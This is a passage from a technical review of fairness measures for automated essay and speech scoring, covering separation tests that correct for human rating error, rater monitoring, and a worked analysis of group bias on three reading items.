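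0.05 × 0.17 + 0.54 × (−0.05) + 0.41 × (−0.29) = −0.14,

which is almost exactly the German speakers' SMD. The same sum for Japanese speakers, 63 percent of whose responses scored 1 or 2, gives +0.10. As a further check, Loukina and colleagues drew a subset of 2,700 responses in which every language had the same distribution of human ratings. The SMDs of the three programs that were blind to language shrank to below 0.02, while the country program's stayed large.

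The SMD still showed a real difference. If a testing company replaced its raters with the good program, the German speakers' average would fall from 3.35 to 3.16, and anyone comparing old scores with new ones would notice. To correct this, developers would need to make the program more accurate at the ends of the scale, because the problem is not specific to German speech.

### Three programs for scoring speech

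Loukina and colleagues then examined real scoring programs. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and software extracted 77 features of delivery and language use, such as fluency, pronunciation and grammar. None measured the content of what the person said. The standard program used all 77 features and one regression for everybody. A second program fitted a separate regression for each native language. The third, called the reduced program, used only the 34 features that differed least between speakers of different native languages who had the same human rating.

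| Program | Correlation with human rating | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Separate regressions | 0.72 | 0.3 | – | 13.5 |
| Reduced | 0.67 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The separate regressions rank first on the overall difference and the reduced program ranks last, but the order is reversed on the conditional difference. Fitting a separate regression for each native language centres the errors on zero in every group, which removes the overall difference by construction. But the score then depends on native language, so two people with equally good answers can get different scores because their native languages differ.

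Even for one program, the direction of the bias could depend on the measure. The standard program's errors averaged 0.11 points lower for German speakers than for Spanish speakers, but 0.16 points higher among responses with the same human rating. The program gives lower scores than human raters do to highly rated responses, and German speakers have many of these, so the overall difference obscures the higher scores they get at any given rating. For Japanese speakers, the overall difference from Spanish speakers was not significant, but the matched difference was −0.33 points on a four-point scale.

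It is unclear how much of this the program causes. Two raters' scores correlated at only 0.66, and a Japanese speaker who gets a 3 is more likely to have had a generous rater than a German speaker who gets a 3. Matching on a single rating can therefore produce gaps in these directions by itself. Loukina and colleagues acknowledged that ratings contain error and perhaps bias, but treated them as exact to keep the analysis simple.

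They also argued that no measure is more important than the others in principle. A company that uses a program in several countries and never compares scores between them might care most about equal accuracy. On an international admission test, where people from all those countries compete for the same places, they thought a large conditional difference would be unacceptable however accurate the program was in each country. Their view of the admission test is hard to dispute, but their view of the company is less convincing, because equal accuracy across countries does not ensure fair scoring for groups within a country.

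### Children's essays and the choice of model

The speech programs were all linear regressions on features that people had designed. Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, applied the same three measures to different types of model. Their essays came from a task in which schoolchildren read an article, decide whether its author has convinced them and support their view with evidence from the text. Each essay is scored from 1 to 4 for its use of evidence.

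The feature-based model had four inputs: the number of pieces of evidence, how specific they were, whether the pupil explained the evidence or just listed it, and the number of words. A neural network learned its own representation of the text, and a hybrid model combined a neural network with hand-made features. Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems*, summarise the results for 735 essays that two people had rated. Boys wrote 48 percent of the essays, Black pupils 68 percent and pupils from low-income families 55 percent.

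The model types had different biases. The hybrid was the fairest, with a significant difference only in overall score accuracy by gender. Gender was the main fairness problem for the scoring system generally, and boys wrote significantly shorter essays. Removing word count from the features made the scores fairer by gender but less accurate.

The ranking of the models is rough because it relies on counting significant results, and with 735 essays, a bias that just misses significance may be as large as one that just reaches it. The comparison by race was also coarse, because only Black pupils were numerous enough to analyse as a group and the comparison group combined everyone else.

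In *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring*, Schaller and colleagues (2024) compared older machine-learning methods, neural networks and large language models on essays by German secondary-school pupils. They grouped the pupils by cognitive ability as well as demographic background. When they trained programs only on essays by higher-ability pupils, or only on essays by lower-ability pupils, they found no bias, but the programs were very inaccurate for pupils unlike those in the training data.

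Some developers now use matched ratings to train a program as well as to check it. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Grading Systems for ESL Learners* (2026) reports that a neural program scored strong essays by second-language writers 10.3 percent lower than native speakers' essays with the same human rating. To reduce this gap, the developers used 17,161 matched pairs of essays, each with one essay by a second-language writer and one by a native speaker. Training penalised the network unless its internal representation of an essay was closer to its representation of the matched essay than to its representation of a third, contrasting essay. The gap fell to 6.2 percent, with a QWK of 0.76.

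### Differential feature functioning

Differential feature functioning is a way to search a scoring program's features for the cause of a gap between equally rated essays. Randall Penfield suggested it in 2016, and Zhang, Dorans and colleagues did so in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring* (2017). The method follows the logic of DIF, with a text feature in place of the test question and the essay's overall score, either the machine score or the human rating, in place of the total test score. A feature functions differentially if its average differs between groups among essays with the same overall score. If essays rated 4 average 320 words in one group and 280 in another, essay length functions differentially.

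Loukina and colleagues used this check to choose the features for their reduced program. They measured how much of the variation in each of the 77 features native language explained beyond the human rating. The median was 3.4 percent and the maximum 11 percent, and they dropped every feature above 3 percent. This halved the conditional difference and lowered the correlation by 0.04, which was a reasonable trade-off, but screening features one at a time has a weakness. When a program combines many features, small biases in the same direction remain while random errors partly cancel, so the combined score can be more biased than any single feature appeared to be.

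A difference in a feature is also not necessarily unfair. Johnson and McCaffrey point out that groups may really differ in the skill a feature measures, in ways the overall score does not fully capture. For example, one group of writers might have a wider vocabulary but weaker organisation than another, and earn the same ratings.

Their more serious objection is algebraic. Suppose that a program has two features, each of which measures the true score with some random error. In a particular group, the features are also too high or too low by fixed amounts, b₁ and b₂:

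X₁ = T + b₁ + error₁

X₂ = T + b₂ + error₂

The machine score is the average of the two, M = (X₁ + X₂)/2, so at any given true score this group's machine scores are off by (b₁ + b₂)/2. To see what happens when an analyst matches on M, write the second feature as

X₂ = M + (X₂ − X₁)/2.

The true score cancels out of X₂ − X₁, leaving b₂ − b₁ and the difference between the two random errors. If those errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, their difference is unrelated to M and averages zero. Among essays with a machine score of s, the expected value of the second feature is therefore

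s + (b₂ − b₁)/2.

The table applies this to three cases, with a comparison group that has no bias on either feature.

| Bias in feature 1 | Bias in feature 2 | Bias in machine score | Matched gap, feature 1 | Matched gap, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

In the first case, feature 2 is fair but appears to favour the group, because the group's machine scores are too low and matching on them compares its members with weaker writers. In the second, both features are biased against the group, but neither shows a gap. The third case has the largest gaps, although the biases cancel and the machine score is fair. The matched gap does not indicate how unfair the score is, because the gap depends on the difference between the two biases and the unfairness depends on their sum. DIF analysis has the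 same problem when it matches on a biased total score.

Johnson and McCaffrey think that matching on the human rating has the same limitations and adds others. In this simple model, though, the human rating would be a much better matching variable if it had no error. The matched gap in each feature would then equal that feature's own bias, −0.4 and 0 in the first case. When the groups' average true scores differ, rating error can again produce a gap in a fair feature and can hide the bias in a biased one. The method is more useful for tracing the source of a bias that an analyst has already established by other means. Johnson and McCaffrey later used it this way on pairs of letters in pupils' answers.

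### Continuous scores and pairwise judgements

These regressions all compare averages, whereas separation concerns whole distributions. When there are only two score categories, an analyst can check separation by comparing error rates, but decimal scores rarely repeat exactly, so there is no table of counts to compare.

One solution turns the question round and tries to guess the group. If separation holds, someone who knows a response's true score learns nothing more about the writer's group from the machine score. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Separation*, describe a measure of this kind from earlier work. In the notation used here, it is the average over all responses of

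ln [P(group | T, M) / P(group | T)],

where "group" means the writer's actual group. The average is zero under separation and positive otherwise. Suppose that 30 percent of responses with a certain true score come from group B, but the figure is 45 percent among those that also have a certain machine score. Those responses contribute 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.70), or about 0.05 on average. The difficulty is that an analyst must estimate the probabilities with further statistical models. Xi and colleagues consider the measure unreliable for this reason, since errors in those models become errors in the fairness result. In essay scoring, the analyst would also have to substitute a human rating for T.

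The proposed criterion, comparative separation, uses paired comparisons instead of ratings. Judges see two responses and decide which is better, a task people find easier and perform more consistently than rating each one. The program's scores also rank the pair. Comparative separation holds if the program is equally likely to agree with the judge regardless of which groups the better and worse responses come from. With two groups, there are four combinations to compare.

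Xi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary separation when responses and scores are either strong or weak. The program orders a pair correctly only if it scores the strong response as strong and the weak one as weak, so the chance of a correct order is the product of its accuracy rates on strong and weak responses. The two-score essay program described earlier had rates of 80 percent in both groups, which gives 64 percent for every combination of groups. If it recognised only 60 percent of group B's strong responses, the figure would fall to 48 percent whenever the better response came from group B. If all four products are equal, the two groups must have the same rate for strong responses and the same rate for weak ones.

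If half of all responses are strong, an analyst needs about twice as many pairs as single ratings, because half of randomly chosen pairs contain two responses of the same quality and are useless for the test. In simulations of three biased programs, 1,000 labelled cases detected the bias in 48, 79 and 79 percent of runs, and 2,000 pairs detected it in 50, 73 and 82 percent. Both methods wrongly flagged a fair program as biased in about 10 percent of runs, because each combines two tests at the 5 percent level.

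Essay scores usually have more than two values, and the proof does not cover such scores. Xi and colleagues tried the method on estimates of how much work 284 software tasks would take. Reweighting the training data cut the group-guessing measure from 0.011 to 0.006, but the rate of violations on the pairwise test barely changed, from 33 percent to 31 percent. They suggest that the program may have had little bias before the reweighting, or that the two criteria may differ for continuous scores.

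A program can satisfy separation and still fail the pairwise test. Suppose it adds the same kind of random error, with a standard deviation of 0.7, to every essay's true score. It will order two essays correctly about 84 percent of the time if their true scores are 3 and 4, and almost always if they are 2 and 5. If most of group A's essays deserve a 3 or a 4 and most of group B's deserve a 2 or a 5, the program will order group B's essays correctly more often and so fail the pairwise test. To use that test on essays, an analyst would have to match pairs on how far apart the two essays are, and a judge who only picks the better essay does not supply that information.

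## Testing separation when human ratings contain error, 2022 to 2023

Matching essays on one human rating assumes that the rating is exact, although trained raters often disagree. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, proposed a test of separation that corrects for rating error, and Johnson and McCaffrey added two more in 2023. An analyst who knows how large the rating errors are can estimate the result of matching on true scores. The 2023 work also gives an algebraic reason to distrust the standardised mean difference (SMD) as a test of separation.

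### Two programs with the same accuracy

In an invented example, two groups of equal size write essays. True scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all the essays, and the group means are +0.5 and −0.5. The variance within each group is therefore 0.75. Two programs, scorer A and scorer B, both have a PRMSE of 0.70.

Scorer A satisfies sufficiency. An essay's true score is its machine score plus an error, T = M + error, where the error has a variance of 0.30 and is independent of the writer's group. Scorer B satisfies separation. Its machine score is M = 0.7T + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.21 and is also independent of group.

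| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| PRMSE | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean machine score, higher group | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Mean machine score, lower group | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| Distance of each from the human mean | 0 | 0.15 |
| Gap in machine scores at equal true scores | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gap in true scores at equal machine scores | 0 | 0.36 |

Scorer A reproduces both human means exactly, so its SMD is zero. To find the gap at equal true scores, take the regression of M on T within one group. M and T have a covariance of 0.45 there, and T has a variance of 0.75, so the slope is 0.6. The line has to pass through the group's means, which gives

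mean of M at a given T = 0.6T + 0.2 in the higher group, and 0.6T − 0.2 in the lower group.

Two equally good essays from different groups therefore get scores that differ by 0.40 on average. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and a university sets its cut at a machine score of 0.5. An essay with a true score of 0.5 then has a 50 percent chance of passing if its writer belongs to the higher group and a 17 percent chance if its writer belongs to the lower group. With scorer B, the chance is 37 percent for both groups.

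Scorer B would nevertheless fail the usual check. If human ratings have an error variance of 0.15, their standard deviation is √1.15, or 1.07. A difference of 0.15 is then an SMD of 0.14, which is above the common limit of 0.10. A company that relied on the SMD would adopt scorer A and reject scorer B.

Ordinary training can produce scorer A. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) points out that a program that learns to predict ratings also learns to predict true scores, because rating errors average zero at every true score. Suppose a program has one feature, which measures the true score with an error variance of 0.50. With that feature alone, it predicts best by multiplying the feature by 0.67, which pulls every score towards the overall average and gives a PRMSE of 0.67. If the program can also identify the writer's group, it predicts better by pulling each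 score towards that group's average. This produces scorer A and raises PRMSE to 0.70. Few developers would supply the group directly, but spelling errors typical of one first language might reveal it just as well, and training that only minimises prediction error will use such features.

### Why equal treatment can produce a mean difference

Johnson and McCaffrey derive scorer B's problem in general form. Measure true scores from their overall mean, so that a group's mean true score μ is its distance from the average. Suppose that the program satisfies separation, that machine scores follow a straight line against true scores, and that M is the best linear predictor of T. Under separation the line is the same in every group:

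mean of M at a given T = slope × T.

The slope is cov(M,T) / var(T). A best linear predictor leaves an error, T − M, that is uncorrelated with M, so cov(M,T) equals var(M). The slope is then var(M) / var(T), which for such a predictor is also its PRMSE. A group's mean machine score is therefore PRMSE × μ. Its mean human rating is μ, because rater errors average out, and the difference between the two is

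mean of M − mean of H = (PRMSE − 1) × μ.

In the example, the difference is (0.70 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.15 for the higher group and +0.15 for the lower one. It is zero only if the program is perfect or the group's mean equals the overall mean. With a PRMSE of 0.70 and a limit of 0.10, a program that treats everyone alike will fail the check for any group whose mean is more than a third of a standard deviation of the human ratings from the overall mean. With a PRMSE of 0.90, that threshold rises to a full standard deviation. This problem affected the language-blind speech program in Loukina and colleagues' experiment, which failed the SMD check for German and Japanese speakers.

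Testing companies often stretch machine scores until their mean and standard deviation match those of the human ratings. Casabianca and colleagues note that this also maximises quadratic weighted kappa, which may help explain its popularity. It multiplies M by SD(H) / SD(M), and after some algebra the group difference becomes

[corr(M,T) / corr(H,T) − 1] × μ.

Rescaling therefore removes the gap exactly when the machine score and a single human rating correlate equally well with the true score. An analyst can check this without observing the true score, because it is equivalent to the machine score correlating with a human rating as highly as two human ratings correlate with each other. According to Johnson and McCaffrey, ETS was using linear regression and often rescaling its scores in this way when Williamson and colleagues recommended the SMD in 2012. Under those conditions, the SMD was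 a more reasonable check of separation than it is for an unscaled score or a neural network.

For scorer B in the example, corr(M,T) is 0.84 and corr(H,T) is 0.93. Rescaling shrinks its group difference from 0.15 to 0.05, so scorer B passes. Rescaling also widens scorer A's group means from ±0.50 to ±0.64, which gives an SMD of 0.13, so scorer A now fails. The verdicts have swapped even though each scorer still ranks the essays in the same order as before. ETS's variant of the SMD, which standardises both sets of scores before comparing them, gives the same results as rescaling and depends on the same condition.

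The rescaled check gets both programs right here by luck. If the raters' reliability fell to 0.50, rescaling would push scorer B's mean for the higher group 0.09 above the human mean. The apparent bias would reverse direction because of the raters, even though the program would be as fair as before.

Rescaling machine scores to match the spread of human ratings can distort scores that are already accurate. Casabianca and colleagues studied a question that asked pupils learning English to describe a picture. The first human rater's scores had a standard deviation of 0.63, and the machine scores had one of 0.57. Two raters correlated at 0.823, so the standard deviation of the true scores was about 0.63 × √0.823, or 0.57, the same as the machine's. The extra spread in the human ratings therefore came from rater error, not from the machine avoiding extreme scores. Machine scores and true scores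 correlated at 0.993. If this program satisfied separation, stretching its scores to a standard deviation of 0.63 would lower the average of a group half a point below the mean by another 0.05 points.

Rescaling also reduces accuracy. Casabianca and colleagues show that PRMSE equals the squared correlation between M and T minus penalties for a wrong mean and a wrong spread. Scorer B's PRMSE falls from 0.70 to 0.64 when its scores are stretched to match the ratings. The original scale may be irrelevant, however, if a statistical model later puts the item scores on a common scale.

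### The false gap from matching on one rating

The obvious fix, comparing machine scores among essays with the same human rating, produces a false gap for scorer B.

As with any unreliable matching score, the best estimate of an essay's true score lies between its rating and its group's mean. A rating's reliability within a group is 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83, so the group mean gets a weight of 0.17. For essays rated exactly 0, the estimated true scores are therefore +0.083 in the higher group and −0.083 in the lower. Although these essays have the same rating, their true quality differs by 0.17 on average between the groups. Scorer B's scores reflect 0.7 of that difference, so it scores the higher group's essays 0.12 higher.

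A regression of M on H and group gives the same answer. Within a group, M and H have a covariance of 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 and H has a variance of 0.90, so the slope is 0.583 instead of the correct 0.70. The groups differ by 0.70 in mean machine score and by 1.00 in mean rating, and

gap = 0.70 − 0.583 × 1.00 = 0.117.

The false gap comes from error in the human ratings, so adding more essays does not remove it. With about 400 essays, the false gap has an even chance of being statistically significant, and with 1,000 it is more than three times its standard error. Rating every essay a second time and averaging the two ratings halves the error variance but only reduces the false gap to 0.06.

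The distortion can also hide a real bias. If scorer B took 0.12 points off every essay from the higher group, the two effects would cancel and the regression would show almost no gap. For scorer A, which favours the higher group, the regression gives a gap of 0.50 when the true one is 0.40. An analyst who sees a matched gap in favour of the higher-scoring group therefore cannot tell from this regression alone how much of it came from the program. Johnson and McCaffrey raise this objection to Loukina and colleagues' 2019 regression, and it applies equally to the comparison by human rating mentioned in ETS's guide.

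### Errors-in-variables regression

The slope came out too low because rating error inflates the variance of H without adding to its covariance with M. Errors-in-variables regression takes the inflation out again. The analyst estimates the variance of the rating errors from essays that two people have rated, then subtracts it:

slope = cov(M,H) / [var(H) − var(error)],

with the covariance and the variance of H both calculated within groups. For scorer B the slope is 0.525 / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.70, and the gap is 0.70 − 0.70 × 1.00 = 0. For scorer A the slope is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60 and the gap is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. Both answers are right.

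| Method | Gap for scorer A | Gap for scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on the true score (the correct answer) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Regression on one human rating and group | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Errors-in-variables regression | 0.40 | 0 |

With more than two groups, the model has one coefficient for each group except a reference group:

M = b₀ + b₁T + (coefficient for the writer's group) + error.

Separation implies that all the group coefficients are zero. Johnson and McCaffrey test this with a Wald test, which compares the estimated coefficients with their sampling error. For two groups, the statistic is

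(coefficient / standard error)²,

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. For K groups the test combines all K − 1 coefficients, allows for the correlations between their estimates and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With 1,000 essays and a well-estimated error variance, scorer A would produce a statistic of about 120.

The correction reduces precision only slightly if the error variance is known. For scorer B with 1,000 essays, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap grows from about 0.07 in the uncorrected regression to 0.08. But the error variance is never known, and a wrong value leaves part of the false gap in place or creates one in the opposite direction. If an analyst assumed an error variance of 0.10 when it was really 0.15, scorer B would show a gap of 0.04 in favour of the higher group. If the analyst assumed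 0.20, the gap would be 0.05 against that group. Sampling error in the variance estimate would typically shift the gap by less than 0.02 with 500 double-rated essays, but could shift it by 0.05 or more with 50.

Many testing programmes already collect the second ratings. Palermo says in *The Quest for Consistency* that American state assessments usually collect them for 10 to 20 percent of written responses. At that rate, a question with 10,000 responses yields at least the 1,000 pairs of ratings that Loukina and colleagues recommend. Essays sent for a second reading because they were hard to score should not count towards this total, since they would make raters look less reliable than they are.

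### A structural equation model with several groups

Errors-in-variables regression fits one slope for everybody and looks for vertical shifts between groups. Johnson and McCaffrey's second method, a structural equation model, comes closer to testing the whole distribution of scores, as separation requires. Such a model represents a quantity that nobody can observe, here T, through its relations to quantities that people can. The version for group g has three equations:

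H = T + rating error

M = a + bT + noise

T = group mean + individual deviation.

In the full model each group has its own intercept a, its own slope b and its own noise variance, as well as its own mean and variance of true scores. The rating-error variance is the same for all. In the reduced model the groups must share a, b and the noise variance, but they may still differ in their true scores. The reduced model is separation, under the assumption that everything is normally distributed. (One sentence of Johnson and McCaffrey's chapter calls the diagram for this model sufficiency, but both the diagram and the constraints describe separation.)

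This method also needs double ratings. One human rating and one machine score per essay provide five statistics per group (two means, two variances and a covariance). The full model already has five other quantities to estimate per group, so these statistics cannot also determine the rating-error variance.

A likelihood-ratio test then compares the two models. Software fits each model by finding the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable. The full model always fits at least as well as the reduced one because it has fewer constraints. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If separation holds, it follows a chi-squared distribution with 3(K − 1) degrees of freedom, one for each constraint in the reduced model. With two groups, there are three degrees of freedom, and the test rejects separation at the 5 percent level when the statistic exceeds 7.81.

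If the test rejects separation, Johnson and McCaffrey recommend looking at the size of the effect in each group. They measure it as the difference between the group's mean machine score under its own line and under a common line:

effect = (group's b − average b) × group mean + (group's a − average a),

where the averages weight each group by its share of the sample. For scorer A the slopes are equal and the intercepts are +0.2 and −0.2, so the effects are +0.2 and −0.2, which add up to the gap of 0.40.

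This summary can be zero even when the test detects a difference between the groups. The program described earlier, whose errors cancelled, scored group B's weak essays 0.3 points too high and its strong ones 0.3 too low. Group A's line is M = T and group B's is M = 0.7 + 0.8T. Both groups have a mean true score of 3.5, where the two lines cross, so the effect for group B is (0.8 − 0.9) × 3.5 + (0.7 − 0.35) = 0, and group A's is also zero. Errors-in-variables regression with a common slope gives zero too. The likelihood-ratio test can detect the difference in slopes, but the analyst then has to compare the two lines at several true scores, especially near any cut score, to see who is affected.

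A difference in noise between groups is another violation that only the structural equation model can detect. Suppose the noise variance in scorer B were 0.21 for one group and 0.42 for the other, with everything else unchanged. Writers whose expected machine score was half a point below the passing score would have a 14 percent chance of passing in the first group and 22 percent in the second. Writers half a point above it would have the same chances of failing.

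### The conditional score method

The structural equation model requires a description of how true scores are distributed within each group, and a wrong description can invalidate the test. The conditional score method doesn't need this description. Johnson and colleagues used it in 2022 to combine the human rating and the machine score into a new matching variable. This variable is a sufficient statistic for the true score, meaning that it holds all the information about T that the two scores contain. The term "sufficient statistic" is older than the fairness criterion called sufficiency and has a different meaning.

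In the general method, for normally distributed errors, the matching variable is

S = H + wM, where w = slope × var(rating error) / var(machine noise).

For scorer B the weight is 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.21 = 0.5, so S = H + 0.5M. The weight is larger when human ratings contain more random error and smaller when machine scores do. Among essays with the same S, the machine score has the same distribution whatever their true scores are, so differences in true scores cannot produce a gap in M. If a gap between groups remains, the program must treat the groups differently.

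In the example, regressing scorer B's M on S within each group gives a slope of 0.5185. The groups differ by 0.70 in mean M and by 1.35 in mean S, and 0.70 − 0.5185 × 1.35 ≈ 0, so the false gap disappears. For scorer A, which also has a weight of 0.5, a gap of 0.31 remains at equal S. This is less than 0.40 because S itself contains part of the biased score.

The method can match essays partly on the machine score being tested because the weight accounts for how that score depends on T. It therefore needs good estimates of the slope and of both error variances, and in practice these have to come from the same data.

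### Assumptions and power

All three methods correct for rating error, but they can fail in different ways. Errors-in-variables regression does not require normality in large samples, but it assumes a straight-line relationship between machine scores and true scores, with the same slope for every group. The structural equation model also assumes a straight line but lets the slope vary by group. Suppose a program gives scores of 2, 3 and 3.5 to essays whose true scores are 2, 3 and 4, regardless of who wrote them. The program satisfies separation perfectly. If one group's essays are spread evenly over the three levels and the other group's all have a true score of 3, the groups have the same mean true score but mean machine scores of 2.83 and 3.00. A straight-line regression would give a bias of 0.17. Machine scores often enough flatten like this near the top of the scale that an analyst should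 plot M against H before trusting any of the tests.

The likelihood-ratio test also assumes that H and M are jointly normal. Human ratings on a three-point or four-point rubric cannot be normally distributed, and tests that compare variances are particularly sensitive to non-normality. Johnson and McCaffrey say that the method's robustness to such violations needs further study.

Johnson and McCaffrey also assume that the rating-error variance is equal across groups, arguing that raters assigned at random cannot make errors that depend on group. Random assignment does ensure that the errors average zero in each group, but raters might still disagree more about one group's essays, such as those in an unfamiliar dialect. If the error variances were 0.10 and 0.20, a structural equation model that used 0.15 for both would estimate scorer B's slope as 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other, when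 it is 0.70 in both. With enough essays, the test would reject a fair program. Errors-in-variables regression would still give the right answer in this case, since it uses only the average error variance. A company with enough double ratings can avoid the problem by estimating the variance separately for each group.

Johnson and McCaffrey suggest that errors-in-variables regression may have less statistical power than the structural equation model, because on one of their three reading items only the latter detected a significant violation. That result is weak evidence of a difference in power. The structural equation model tests for three kinds of difference, so it may have detected one that the regression wasn't designed to detect, or the result may have come from scores that were not normally distributed.

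If the only violation is a constant shift, the regression should usually have more power. The structural equation model also tests for differences in slopes and noise, so with two groups its statistic has to exceed 7.81 instead of 3.84. For a shift that a one-degree-of-freedom test would detect 80 percent of the time, a three-degree-of-freedom test with the same information would succeed about 64 percent of the time. If slopes or noise differ between groups, the regression may have almost no power. Running both is sensible because a disagreement between them can help the analyst identify the kind of violation. Johnson and McCaffrey leave a comparison with the conditional score method to future research.

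Statistical significance is a poor basis for a decision when a question has many thousands of responses, because almost any scoring program will fail the test. Johnson and McCaffrey follow ETS's guide and set no general threshold for the size of a gap. This is reasonable, but it lets a company choose a threshold after seeing the results, and it would be better to choose one beforehand.

### Checking the raters

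All three tests assume that human ratings are unbiased given T, so none of them can detect a bias that the raters share and the program has learned. Johnson and McCaffrey warn that a machine trained on biased ratings is more likely to copy the bias than to correct it.

Companies commonly check their raters with validity samples, which are responses that several experts have scored and agreed on. The company mixes these with ordinary responses, without telling raters which are which, and compares the raters' scores with the experts'. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* calls this practice seeding. Statistical models of rater behaviour can also identify people who consistently score higher or lower than the experts or other raters, so that the company can retrain or remove them.

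ETS's guide, by McCaffrey and colleagues, sets out a longer sequence: qualifying tests before raters start, real-time monitoring, monitoring of each rater over longer periods, retraining, cancelling bad ratings, and checking for drift, a gradual change in how raters apply the rubric.

Clearer rubrics also help. The Center for Assessment gives the example of a rubric that reserved a 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details from the passage. The revised version required a particular concept and two supporting details. Changes like this improved agreement between raters by up to 30 percent. In the tests above, better agreement reduces the error variance and therefore the correction.

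However, the Center for Assessment points out that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in ratings. If two raters both take half a point off the same group's essays, they agree perfectly, and an analyst who estimates error variance from their ratings will get zero.

A few biased raters do little harm if the company assigns responses at random. Suppose 5 percent of raters take half a point off every essay they score from one group. The group's average rating falls by 0.025 points, and most of the effect shows up as ordinary disagreement between raters, which the tests already correct for.

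Without random assignment, errors-in-variables regression can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose one scoring centre is 0.2 points too severe and handles all the essays from the lower-scoring group. That group's ratings would be 0.2 points too low, and the regression would wrongly show scorer B favouring the group by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 points. Double rating within the same centre would not reveal the mistake, because both raters would be equally severe.

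Validity samples could reveal a rater's bias against a group, but companies generally use them to judge raters one at a time, and checking for bias takes more essays. Suppose that a rater's scores differ from the experts' with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Fifty seeded essays measure the rater's overall severity with a margin of error of about 0.14 points. If 25 of those essays come from one group and 25 from another, the difference in the rater's severity between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.28 points, twice as large. To detect bias against a group, a company therefore has to seed enough essays from that group. It also has to choose experts who do not share the bias.

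## Three reading items: finding a separation failure and what it costs to remove it

Johnson and McCaffrey tried errors-in-variables regression and the structural equation model on three questions from a large reading test for middle-school students. On one question, the scoring program gave some groups noticeably higher scores than others for equally good answers. They looked for the cause, then retrained the program to reduce the bias, which made its scores less accurate.

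### The questions and the scoring program

All three items were about a passage on an animal's habitat and behaviour. Item 1 asked for evidence from the passage about a claim, Item 2 asked for two pieces of evidence, and Item 3 asked students to compare two positions and argue which was more persuasive. Raters scored Items 1 and 2 on a three-point scale and Item 3 on a four-point scale.

Items 1 and 2 had about 18,500 responses each, and Item 3 had about 16,200. A randomly assigned person rated each response, and a second person rated about 5 percent of them. That gave about 800 to 900 pairs of ratings per item, slightly fewer than the 1,000 that Loukina and colleagues recommend but probably enough for raters who agreed this well.

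The scoring program was very simple. Its features recorded which pairs of adjacent characters appeared in a response, so an answer containing the word "two" had the pairs "tw" and "wo". The test taker's group was not one of the features. The program predicted the human rating with a lasso, a linear regression that also penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Johnson and McCaffrey split the responses into ten parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other nine.

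| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.911 | 0.907 | 0.876 |
| Correlation between rater and machine | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.738 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.707 |
| PRMSE | 0.777 | 0.683 | 0.622 |

On Items 2 and 3, the program's correlation with a rater is more than 0.10 below the correlation between two raters. The program therefore fails one of the accuracy checks in the 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues, even before groups are compared. On Item 3, it leaves 38 percent of the variance in true scores unexplained, enough that its errors could differ substantially by group.

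### Where the two tests disagree

Johnson and McCaffrey compared seven racial and ethnic groups, so the likelihood-ratio test of the structural equation model has 18 degrees of freedom and the Wald test of the regression has 6.

| | Needed for significance at 5% | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 28.9 | 84.5 | 139.8 | 396.4 |
| Wald statistic | 12.6 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 212.5 |

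The tests agree on Items 1 and 3 but not on Item 2, where the Wald test has a p-value of 0.13. The groups may differ in a way that only the structural equation model tests for, or the model's assumptions may be wrong.

Even the full model fits these data poorly, which is evidence against the assumptions. Its misfit statistics are 80, 55 and 437, and with 27 degrees of freedom any value above about 40 is significant. The likelihood-ratio statistics are therefore hard to trust on their own. The regression independently supports them for Item 3, but nothing else supports them for Item 2.

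### Who gains and who loses

The table gives each group's effect, in points, from the errors-in-variables regression. A positive number means the program scores the group higher than average among responses with the same true score.

| Group | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −0.006 | −0.022 | −0.116 |
| Asian | +0.041 | +0.035 | +0.108 |
| Black | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.084 |
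| Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | −0.018 | −0.009 | −0.095 |
| Hispanic | −0.002 | +0.005 | −0.060 |
| White | −0.001 | −0.003 | +0.038 |
| Multiracial, not Hispanic | +0.012 | −0.007 | +0.066 |

On Items 1 and 2, even the widest gaps between groups are small enough that few people would worry about them. On Item 1, the widest gap is 0.059 points, or 0.084 standard deviations, between Asian students and Hawaiian or Pacific Islander students. (The chapter's text gives 0.047 as the largest gap, but its table shows this wider one.) On Item 2, it is 0.057 points, or 0.097 standard deviations, between Asian students and American Indian or Alaska Native students.

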